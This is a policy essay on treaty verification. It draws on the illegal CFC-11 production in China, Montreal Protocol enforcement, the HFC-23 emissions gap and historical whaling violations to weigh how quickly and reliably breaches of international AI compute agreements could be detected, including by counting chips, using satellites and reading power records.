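The government continued to deny that the practice was widespread. In May 2019 a centre under the ministry told China Daily that large-scale use was "impossible" (Hou, 2019, *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*). Its main evidence was a mass balance. According to the foam industry's association, the quantity of legal blowing agents that China used from 2011 to 2017 matched the quantity of foam it produced, which implied that little CFC-11 could have been used. But a factory that bought an illegal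 blowing agent might well have left both the chemical and the resulting foam out of its figures, and the totals would still have matched.

The same statement shows that Chinese officials had come across the problem long before 2018. From 2010 to mid-2018, they dealt with 14 cases involving CFC-11 and destroyed 84 tonnes of it. Seizures on this scale would have looked like ordinary local crime. Only the atmospheric measurements gave a total for all the uncaught producers.

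That total was far larger than the amount inspectors found. The protocol's technology experts estimated illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, which is more than the extra emissions because much of the gas stays in the foam. The three hidden plants held 43 tonnes of CFC-11 and about 248 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, enough to make roughly 220 tonnes more. A plant's annual output can't be determined from its stocks on the day of a raid, but Clare Perry of EIA told Cooling Post that the three plants had too little capacity to account for the estimated production.

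The atmospheric evidence suggests that inspectors missed many other small plants, or a few large ones. The technology panel examined both possibilities, including secret production runs at large factories that normally make HCFC-22. Yang takes the small size of the plants inspectors found as a sign that there had been no widespread return to CFC production, but the atmospheric evidence makes that hard to accept.

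The government took enforcement seriously, whatever its view of the scale of illegal production. In November 2018 it acknowledged that its system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak". It gave provincial inspectors portable detectors and built new testing laboratories. Ten makers of HCFC-22 set up a hotline and offered informants between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan. The ministry also planned to start building its own network of air-monitoring stations in 2021.

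Perhaps the most useful change was to monitor the raw material, carbon tetrachloride. Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, had urged the government to concentrate on it, Dialogue Earth reported. From June 2019 the ministry kept teams at all 16 plants that produced it as a by-product, replacing the teams every two weeks. It also ordered the plants to install meters to record their output continuously. Watching 16 plants is far easier than searching thousands of foam workshops, and proposals to control AI through the few companies that make advanced chips follow the same reasoning.

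### The fall in emissions

In February 2021, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that global emissions had dropped by 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the level before the increase. The difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the hemispheres had narrowed again. In Hawaii, CFC-11 no longer rose and fell with the other pollutants from eastern Asia, although the winds still brought as much air from there.

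The stations in South Korea and Japan recorded the same decline closer to its source. Eastern China's emissions in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. This drop accounts for roughly 60% of the global fall, with a wide margin of error. Other governments therefore did not have to rely on China's word that its enforcement had worked. Emissions probably also fell elsewhere, given the remaining 40%, but the measurements could not establish where.

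Montzka and colleagues think that enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall in CFC-11 emissions. The pandemic did not cause it, because emissions had returned to their earlier level before the end of 2019. But in eastern China, emissions of two related gases dropped suddenly before the first study appeared in May 2018: CFC-12 in about 2016 and carbon tetrachloride in about 2017. Both gases can escape when a factory makes CFC-11, so some production may have stopped before the study, while foam makers went on using up their stocks. If so, exposure and inspections would have hastened a decline that had already begun for some other reason.

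Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that unreported production added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the air by 2019. This will delay the ozone layer's recovery by about five to 16 months, averaged over the globe. More of the illegal gas remains in insulation, including up to 112,000 tonnes in eastern China, and will keep leaking for decades.

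## Why did official ozone reports miss banned emissions, and what has changed since?

While Chinese foam makers were using thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year, governments were reporting almost no production of it to the Ozone Secretariat. The secretariat had no grounds to object, because its staff compare each country's report with a limit or with another report, and a false report of zero can pass both checks.

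### How the secretariat checks the figures

Each government has until the end of September to report its figures for the previous calendar year. The secretariat uses them to calculate production and consumption, weights each gas by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11, and checks the totals against the country's limits.

This review finds late reports, arithmetic errors and totals above the limit. It can also find some false trade figures, because a shipment should appear in two countries' records. If one country reports sending 100 tonnes to a neighbour that reports receiving 60, officials can look for the other 40. But gas made and sold within one country leaves no second record. Once the phase-out is complete the limit is zero, so hiding production only requires leaving that entry in the report blank.

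The figures for the raw material would not necessarily have exposed the fraud either. To make 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11, a factory needs about 11,200 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. Suppose a chemical plant makes that much as a by-product and sells it as feedstock to a trader, who passes it on to a hidden CFC-11 factory. The country's report would show:

carbon tetrachloride: 11,200 made − 11,200 used as feedstock = 0

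CFC-11: nothing declared = 0

The first line is true in a way, because the hidden factory did turn the carbon tetrachloride into another chemical. An inspector would have to trace the liquid to its final user to learn which chemical it became.

In 1999 the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members help developing countries comply, agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. Auditors visited the listed factories and checked that production had fallen as promised, but the later producers had set up elsewhere.

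Scientists compare governments' reports with air measurements in the assessments they write for the parties every four years. The annual compliance review does not include this comparison.

### What happens when a government admits a breach

The parties agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 on a noncompliance procedure run by an Implementation Committee, according to *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of that summer's treaty talks. The committee has ten member countries, two from each of five regions. A case can begin when a government reports itself, when the secretariat notices a problem in the figures, or when one government accuses another. The committee usually negotiates a plan with yearly targets and submits it to the annual meeting of all the parties for a decision. The parties can offer money and technical help, issue a caution or suspend some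 of a country's rights under the treaty. Neither the committee nor the secretariat can gather information inside a country without its government's invitation.

In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the January 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. That December the treaty's parties supported international aid for Russia but attached conditions. Russia had to supply detailed data on its factories, and donors could hold back their money if it failed to answer the committee's questions. It could export the gases only to a few former Soviet republics, a restriction the parties adopted over its objection. In 1998 a group of donor countries agreed, through the World Bank, to pay for closing the remaining plants, and production ended in December 2000.

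That was almost five years late, but the procedure had worked. The committee knew which factories were still running and what it would cost to close them, and Russia wanted the money enough to accept conditions. None of this would have been possible if Russia had reported zero.

The harshest penalty so far was also based on a country's own figures. North Korea had reported using more HCFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs, than its limit allowed. In November 2025 the parties suspended its right to trade HCFCs with other members, the first such suspension under the treaty. A government that falsified its reports would have avoided this penalty, at least for a while.

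The noncompliance procedure was poorly suited to the CFC-11 case. Inspectors had found illegal factories in China, but China's annual reports showed no excess for the committee to act on, and the Chinese government was presenting itself as the enforcer. The parties never formally found China in noncompliance. At their November 2018 meeting in Quito, they asked their expert panels to investigate and invited members to share what they knew. In *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs*, an EIA statement released for that meeting, Clare Perry called the compliance regime "not fit-for-purpose". That criticism is fair for secret production but too harsh for the whole procedure, given what it achieved in Russia.

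In November 2025 the parties could not confirm the committee's membership because of a dispute over who should represent the Eastern European states. They resolved the dispute at a special meeting the following July.

### New gas sold as recycled

Russia was open about how much it produced, but not about where all the gas went. In the mid-1990s Russian factories supplied much of a large illegal trade in CFCs. Rich countries were ending production, and the United States also taxed CFCs heavily, but millions of cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. By 1995 customs officers in Miami ranked CFCs second only to drugs among smuggled goods.

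One popular smuggling method was to ship new CFCs with papers describing them as recycled. Importing countries that banned new CFCs often let recycled ones in, and the parties had agreed in 1992 to leave used and recycled gas out of the calculation of consumption to encourage recycling. If a smuggler shipped 500 tonnes of new CFC-12 this way, it added nothing to the importing country's declared consumption.

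Laboratory tests could not easily show that CFCs sold as recycled were actually new. Recycling removes oil, water and other contaminants, and a molecule of CFC-12 is the same whether it is new or has spent years in a refrigerator. A smuggler could also add a little oil to new gas to make it look used. Customs officers had a better chance of detecting the fraud if they asked where the gas had come from and whether that country had enough recycling equipment to produce so much of it.

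In 1997 the parties agreed that every country should license imports and exports of these gases, including used and recycled ones. Licences made it easier to compare the exporting country's record of a shipment with the importing country's. They would have done little about the CFC-11 that Chinese factories sold to Chinese foam makers, since it never crossed a border.

### Leaks that the rules allow

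The feedstock exemption is much larger, and it causes harm even when everyone obeys the rules. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of feedstock escapes into the air. The protocol's technology panel now uses 3.6% as its most likely figure for losses during production, transport and use.

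Feedstock use has also grown, and the treaty's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) listed its rapid expansion among the main concerns for ozone this century. Reimann and colleagues project that continuing feedstock emissions will delay the ozone layer's full recovery by about seven years, compared with an estimated five to 16 months for illegal CFC-11. The two studies may measure recovery somewhat differently, but the gap between their estimates is so large that the lawful feedstock leaks are very probably the bigger problem.

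The parties would have to change the rule to fix this. Better verification would not fix it, because a country could report its feedstock perfectly and still release the gas. In 2024 the parties adopted a decision on reducing feedstock emissions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that a year later, a negotiating group on the subject could not reach agreement.

### Ten thousand tonnes without an explanation

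Permitted production also makes it hard to tell who is releasing HFC-23. This gas does not harm ozone, but over a century a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to IISD, a policy institute. It forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. Countries are phasing out HCFC-22 as a refrigerant, but companies may still make it as feedstock, mainly for plastics such as non-stick coatings. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the protocol to HFCs, requires factories to destroy the by-product "to the extent practicable".

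Governments report that the factories destroy or capture almost all of their HFC-23. TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), a report by the technology panel, lists 23,809 tonnes generated and 1,003 tonnes released in 2024. By those figures, the factories kept about 96% out of the air. The same report puts emissions calculated from air measurements at about 14,000 tonnes, give or take 1,000.

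That second figure is hard to dispute, because HFC-23 survives for about 222 years and almost everything that factories release stays in the air. In 2023 its average concentration was 36.8 parts per trillion, up 0.97 from the year before. One part per trillion of HFC-23 throughout the atmosphere weighs roughly 12,400 tonnes. The mass balance that scientists used for CFC-11 then gives:

(0.97 × 12,400) + (36.8 × 12,400 ÷ 222) ≈ 14,100 tonnes

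*Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), a report by the protocol's scientific panel, used a fuller model and estimated emissions of 14,200 tonnes. Even if none of the gas had broken down, its increase in the atmosphere would have required emissions of about 12,000 tonnes, whereas governments had reported 959 tonnes.

Reported and measured emissions differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year from 1995 to 2014. A wider gap opened in 2015 and grew until 2018, while a few developing countries reported destroying more and more of the gas. Measured emissions peaked at about 17,000 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019, then fell, and have stayed near 14,000 since 2022.

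Some of the gas comes from sources the reports don't cover, such as the manufacture of plastics from HCFC-22, which TEAP estimates emits 500 to 2,500 tonnes a year. Chemical reactions in the air add less than about 200 tonnes. TEAP cannot explain the remaining 10,000 tonnes or so, and now questions whether the reported data are complete. If the missing gas all comes from the declared factories, and they generate as much as they report, they are keeping only about half of what they generate out of the air.

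Stations in South Korea and elsewhere give part of the answer for 2023:

| Area | Reported by-product emissions (tonnes) | Emissions calculated from air measurements (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 902 | 5,600 ± 700 (eastern China only) |
| South Korea | 0 | 230 ± 20 |
| Japan | 0.04 | 100 ± 70 (western Japan only) |
| North Korea | 8 | 10 ± 10 |
| Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States | 44 | No estimate |
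| World | 959 | 14,200 ± 700 |

The columns don't cover exactly the same emissions, because air samples include HFC-23 from every source. That could explain a small difference such as South Korea's, but it is unlikely to explain eastern China's, which makes up about 40% of the global gap.

The regional estimates account for only 43% of global emissions, which leaves about 8,000 tonnes not traced to any region. The five countries in the table without estimates generated only about 1,700 tonnes of HFC-23, or 7% of the declared total, so they could not account for the gap even if they had vented all of it. Much of the rest must therefore come from places whose emissions the stations cannot detect, such as other parts of China, from HFC-23 that nobody declared, or from an unidentified source.

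One possible motive is that, until about 2015, factories in developing countries could earn money by destroying HFC-23 and selling the resulting carbon credits. TEAP mentioned the coincidence to delegates in 2025 but warned that any link would be speculative. Differences in method may also contribute, since governments don't describe their calculations in enough detail for TEAP to be confident that they all use the same method.

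Illegal CFC-11 production fell sharply within about a year of its exposure, whereas the HFC-23 gap has lasted more than a decade. One reason is that finding CFC-11 in a barrel of new foam ingredients is enough to show a breach. HFC-23 is an expected by-product of making HCFC-22, so an inspector has to establish how much of it a factory generated and how much it destroyed. An AI agreement that limited training but allowed inference would create a similar problem, because a busy data centre could be running lawful inference.

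### Stations, licences and money

The measurements that exposed both problems came from networks that scientists built for research rather than enforcement. Many stations are at remote sites, which are suitable for estimating total global emissions but, as with CFC-11, not for locating a source. Enforcement requires stations downwind of industrial regions, like those in South Korea and Japan. Large areas have no such stations, especially in the Global South.

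Since the CFC-11 case, the parties have spent years discussing how to fill these gaps. In 2024 they ordered an evaluation of possible sites. In 2025 they let the secretariat spend up to $100,000 of its reserves on monitoring work and asked TEAP to estimate the cost of a few pilot projects, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). For comparison, the secretariat's 2026 budget was $5.9 million.

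The parties met again in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026 but made no decision on new stations. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they discussed governance, financing, data-sharing and liability, but could not agree on matters such as operating arrangements for host countries. Their difficulty is understandable, because a government that hosts a station may be helping to collect evidence against its own factories or its neighbours'.

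In Kigali, the parties also reached no decision on plans to improve licensing, data reporting and the fight against illegal trade. They could not agree even on extra voluntary tools for countries, and they will return to the subject in 2027.

On HFC-23, the parties agreed to encourage countries to share emissions estimates based on air measurements, again voluntarily, and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. They had made several similar requests before. At the 2025 meeting, some delegates had already asked what another round of reports would achieve. The parties had then invited members to supply more information about their emissions and methods, but only China, the European Union, Peru and Russia did.

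They will soon have more science to work with, as the executive summary of the 2026 assessment is out and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). TEAP took its latest HFC-23 measurements from this assessment. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. But the agency warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing as the monitoring network shrinks, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

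The Multilateral Fund is also short of money. In Kigali the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million is unspent money from earlier years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks that TEAP had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. Australia and the United States had argued in July that the previous round, worth almost $1 billion, far exceeded what developing countries needed. The large unspent sum gives that argument some support, although slow spending can also mean that projects are late.

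The secretariat depends on a separate trust fund. In July 2026, secretariat staff told delegates that if members keep paying only 75% of their contributions and spending stays at its usual rate, the fund will fall below its required reserve by 2031 and the secretariat will be unable to operate. To save money, the parties will try a shorter preparatory meeting in 2027. They also reduced the reporting duties of several expert committees, including the one on foams, which will now normally report every two years.

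## How soon and how surely must a violation be detected?

A report every two years may be enough to keep track of old foam that leaks over decades, but an AI developer could train a forbidden model and copy it in far less time. How quickly a verifier must find a breach depends on how fast the breach does its damage. Past detection lags were long:

| Violation | Start | First anomaly | Public exposure | Detection lag | Who exposed it |
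|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | 1948–49 | Early 1950s, reports of hunting out of season | 1993 | About 45 years | A Russian presidential adviser |
| False sperm whale lengths from Japanese factory ships | 1960s or earlier | 1964, too many whales just above the legal minimum | 2015 | About 50 years | Biologists using secret Soviet records |
| Excess catch of southern bluefin tuna | 1985–90 | Early 1990s, scientists' worries about unreported catches | 2006 | 16–21 years | A panel using auction records, and an Australian official |
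| CFC-11 production | About 2013 | After 2012, a slower decline in the air | 2018 | About 5 years | Atmospheric scientists |

In the whaling and tuna cases, most of the delay came after the first clue. Other whaling nations had heard about illegal Soviet hunting some 40 years before the disclosure, and Ivashchenko and Clapham describe the campaign as "undetected, or at least unacknowledged". The tuna finding became public partly by accident. The Australian official, Richard McLoughlin, made his accusation at a private university forum and apparently didn't know he was being recorded until the recording appeared on the university's website, according to the campaign group Sea Shepherd. The science itself took up most of the time only in the CFC-11 case. A body willing to investigate the evidence that governments already had would probably have helped the whales more than better instruments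 would have.

The table can't give a detection rate, because it includes only detected violations. It leaves out the HFC-23 gap, for example, because after 11 years nobody has established who is responsible. It may also make detection of recent violations look faster than it is. A fraud that began in 2013 and stays hidden for 45 years won't appear in a table like this until 2058, so the short lag for CFC-11 doesn't prove that detection has improved.

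The record of nuclear treaties has the same limitation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures, while weaker predecessors missed major violations. That is encouraging, but the record would look the same if the strongest systems had missed a violation that nobody ever found.

### The timing test

Verification works in time if

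detection delay + response delay < time the violation needs to do its harm.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets a similar standard, that a warning should come before a country gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage.

Illegal CFC-11 emissions damaged the ozone layer gradually, so discovering them late was still very useful. Emissions returned to their earlier level within about a year after the violation was exposed, which prevented decades of further harm. Illegal whaling sometimes did its damage much faster. The humpback populations near Australia and New Zealand collapsed after two seasons of heavy Soviet hunting, so a verifier that needed two years to detect the hunting would have been too late to save them.

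Frontier training runs take months. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates that they have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and will reach a practical limit of around nine months in about 2027. The limit exists because a developer who wants the best model by a fixed date has to start a longer run earlier, with worse algorithms and chips. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar, which together make 4.05. In a simple version of the calculation, a run lasting L years is worth an amount proportional to

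L × 4.05^(−L).

This is largest when L is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). The CFC-11 lag, the shortest in the table, was about seven times as long.

The rest of the industry would keep advancing during such a lag. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Five years at that rate would multiply it by nearly 100. Competitors are also close together. On tests of cyber skills, the best downloadable model scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. A secret run of six or seven months could therefore matter a good deal to the balance between rivals.

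In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a Canadian professor, warns that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model. Other countries might still be able to prepare defences or restrict the model's use after a late finding, but they couldn't recover every copy.

Some instruments could be fast enough. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter could detect most disguised training runs within a day, though someone must first know where to put the meter. Governments would then have to agree on what the readings meant and how to respond, which could easily take longer than detecting the run.

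### A response window that shrinks

The time available to detect a violation may also shrink while everyone complies. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan modelled two countries that pause developing more capable AI when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because at first it progresses mostly by absorbing the leader's ideas, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes.

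But both countries keep installing chips during the pause. A secret programme that starts a year into it needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months. A verifier that takes ten months to find a breach would pass the timing test on the first day of the pause but fail it a year later, even though neither country's declared models had changed.

Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and two assumptions shorten the window. First, computing capacity in the model doubles every six months, whereas Epoch AI finds that new capacity is doubling about every nine. Second, Gan defines the harm as being overtaken. In the same scenario, a leader that restarts after a three-year pause still reaches the most advanced stage first, so the follower's secret programme would not be decisive if only finishing first mattered.

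### What several checks can catch together

No single check will catch every breach. Suppose three independent checks each catch a given breach 30% of the time. The chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so at least one catches it 66% of the time. With six such checks, that rises to 88%.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six largely independent layers of this kind. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The researchers expect a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them.

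The arithmetic fails if the checks share a weakness. Suppose inspectors count chips, read power meters and audit computer logs, but only at the data centres on a company's own list. All three checks would miss a forbidden project at an unlisted site, so together they may do no better than one. The Chinese foam industry's totals for chemicals and foam had a similar weakness, since a factory using CFC-11 could have left itself out of both.

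Extra checks also do little good if they all cover the same way of cheating. A violator could lie about the work at a known data centre or build a secret one, and would sensibly choose whichever was safer. If inspectors would catch 90% of the lies but only 20% of the secret sites, the overall chance of detection is about 20% by Baker and colleagues' reasoning, and it would stay there even if inspectors caught 99% of the lies.

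### Why most alarms may be false

A sensitive check can still produce mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, of which 10 are breaking the rules. Their test catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites:

true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

Only about 15% of the alarms are real. If a government imposed sanctions after every alarm, it would punish far more innocent operators than guilty ones. After dozens of false alarms, a government might ignore the next real one.

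A second, independent test of the flagged sites, with the same accuracy, would leave about eight true alarms and two or three false ones. Inspectors could be fairly confident in each accusation, but they would miss about two of the ten breaches instead of one. If they instead ran three such tests on every site and acted on any alarm, they would miss almost nothing but would wrongly flag about 141 compliant sites. Acting on a single alarm is therefore reasonable if it leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to a penalty.

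Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the computers, and only then impose partial penalties. This protects innocent operators, but each step uses some of the time that the timing test allows. A temporary shutdown early in the process would be costly for an innocent company, yet it might be the only step that stops a nearly finished run.

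### When the risk of exposure deters

A verifier doesn't have to catch every violator if the risk of exposure persuades most of them to comply. In the simplest case, cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × loss if caught > chance of escape × gain from cheating.

In Gan's example, compliance is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and the race that follows detection is worth 1.0. A country that cheats therefore stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, so cheating and complying have equal expected value when the chance of detection is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. That threshold is low, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The chance of detection also depends on how much time there is to find the breach. Monitoring that has a 32% chance of finding a breach within 12 months has only a 17% chance of finding it within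 5.7 months.

The penalty must also be credible. In Gan's model, the other country responds to cheating by restarting its own AI development. The scenario behind the model assumes that an all-out race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race during the first six months of the pause, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Whaling nations faced a milder version of this problem because they feared that accusing the Soviet Union would destroy the treaty they wanted to protect.

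The condition also treats a country as a single actor that receives both the gains and the losses. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* points out that most environmental crime is a rational gamble for large profits against weak penalties, but Soviet whaling was not. Soviet whaling makes more sense as a gamble by individuals. Ivashchenko and colleagues found that crews earned monthly bonuses, so they kept a bonus for a good January even if they missed the February target. A small group of officials, led by the fisheries minister Alexander Ishkov, promoted the industry's expansion. When a public scandal brought down the whaling captain Alexei Solyanik in 1965, the discussion centred on his tyrannical treatment of his crews and never mentioned the illegal catches.

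For people in those jobs, missing a monthly target was a more immediate danger than a foreign accusation years later. A treaty penalty on the state would have deterred them only if the state had penalised them in turn. The head of an AI laboratory or a military programme could likewise gain personally from a forbidden training run, even if the country would lose far more if the run were discovered.

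### Three inspections or seven?

Calculations like these can show how likely a check is to miss a breach, but not how much risk a government should accept. In 1958, for example, technical experts from both sides of the Cold War agreed on how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Political negotiators then found they were far apart on how the control system would operate, according to the US National Academies.

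Underground tests caused the most trouble. A seismograph could detect a tremor but could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In an oral history published by ADST (2016), an American participant recalled that his side would accept no plan without on-site inspection, "to be foolproof". The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. The United States first sought 10 to 20 inspections a year and later lowered its demand to seven (Science for Peace, 1984), while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered up to three.

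Seismology could help to estimate the chance of catching a secret test, but it could not determine how high that chance had to be. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 70 unexplained tremors a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Seven visits would give them a 10% chance of finding the test, and three would give them about 4%. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither number of visits would make the ban foolproof.

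Daley calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. Even within the Kennedy administration, officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson reported that advances in seismology had made the American demand for inspections look unwarranted.

Opponents of a ban could also exploit real doubts. It was physically possible to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, but whether a country could do this secretly depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and then argue that any remaining chance of secret testing ruled out a treaty.

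The negotiators never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests, so it needed no such inspections. Nobody can know whether three inspections a year would have deterred cheating, but the demand for greater certainty helped produce a treaty that let countries keep testing underground.

### How much doubt could an AI agreement tolerate?

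The later debate over a complete test ban was partly about how much a missed violation would matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports that supporters thought any undetected tests would be too small to affect the strategic balance, while opponents feared that such tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage.

Specialists in AI verification disagree along similar lines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that checks that each have gaps could together form an effective regime, and that the search for a perfect system shouldn't prevent a good one. Gan's 32% supports this view, since a country may decide not to cheat even when detection is far from certain.

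By contrast, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an agreement based only on verification would become unstable if states thought a rival could suddenly break it and gain a decisive advantage. Nearly instant detection would help because it might leave the rival only hours to finish. Without it, a 68% chance of success is alarming if a single success could be decisive or irreversible.

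In Gan's example, keeping the chance of a successful secret advance below 5% would require about eight times as much monitoring at the start of the pause as deterrence does. That is more than four times the most that either country would accept, so insisting on near certainty would leave them with no agreement.

The right standard therefore depends on the rule. A verifier can miss some small breaches of a computing limit and still discourage them, much as a fisheries inspector can. An agreement meant to prevent even one dangerous model from being built can't rely on deterrence alone.

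Governments could also try to slow violations down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that destroying chips would lengthen the "breakout time" between starting a forbidden project and succeeding, provided that algorithms did not improve. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding a secret project each month, they will find a six-month project 47% of the time and a two-year project 92% of the time. But the monthly chance may fall, because a project with fewer chips can use a smaller building, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that smaller hidden facilities are harder to detect.

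## Can AI chips and data centres be counted without relying on their owners' word?

Scientists found hidden CFC-11 production because the gas leaked into air that anyone could sample. AI chips leak nothing comparable, and their owners don't sell them publicly, as traders sell whale meat. But several companies have to make, package and ship a chip before anyone can use it, and a running chip draws electricity and gives off heat. A verifier could probably use these traces to count most new chips without trusting their owners. Chips that were sold before an agreement began, or that are kept in small buildings, are much harder to count.

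### Following the sales

Chip manufacturers' output is the closest substitute for atmospheric measurements, because it gives a world total to compare with declared holdings. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, reports that Epoch AI used public information to count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and trace 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

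Purchase records can show who owns AI chips, but not which building they are in or whether the owner has lent them to somebody else. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites and a fuller search would find more.

The sales records of TSMC in Taiwan and Nvidia in California are independent evidence of how many chips a Chinese company has imported. China would have less reason to trust Nvidia's figures on American buyers, so it would probably want inspectors in the factories. There are few factories to visit. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier could compare memory deliveries with the number of chips a factory reports.

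*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten methods, five of which a country could use without the other side's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Customs data might show that a country is importing far more chips than its declared data centres could hold, and banks could flag unusually large purchases. But customs data would miss chips that a country makes for itself, and buyers can hide their identity by using shell companies.

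### What satellites and power records can show

A large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite because of its cooling equipment. Researchers often measure a site's size in H100s, after an Nvidia chip that was among the best in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs disappear as a site gets smaller:

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
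| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly on much bigger buildings |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The smallest of these sites fits in a 12-metre container. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is one test with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the test did not include a government trying to hide a building. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could be deliberately hidden, although this would be difficult at the upper end.

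Whether this is good enough depends on the limit in the agreement. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second for each chip, a site with 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in

10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

A site with 1,000 AI chips could break a 10²⁵ FLOP limit in about 290 days, and a satellite could miss a building that small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same site would reach in 29 days. The draft treaty would also require monitoring of clusters as small as about 16 H100s, which are far too small for any satellite to recognise.

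Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, unlike an office, so a 10-megawatt site would stand out in a utility company's accounts. But smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run all night, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. The records can therefore be used to list places to visit, but not to tell which of them contain AI chips.

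A utility's accounts also aren't independent evidence if the suspect is a state. A government can use them to check a company, but a rival government would need permission or spies to see them, and the suspected state could alter them first. A site with its own power station might not appear in them. Satellites are more independent because they need no cooperation from the country below.

Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted messages and human sources. Insiders are especially useful because they may know what a plain building contains. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to Senator Warner's office in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). But insider reports are also less likely at smaller sites, because fewer people work there.

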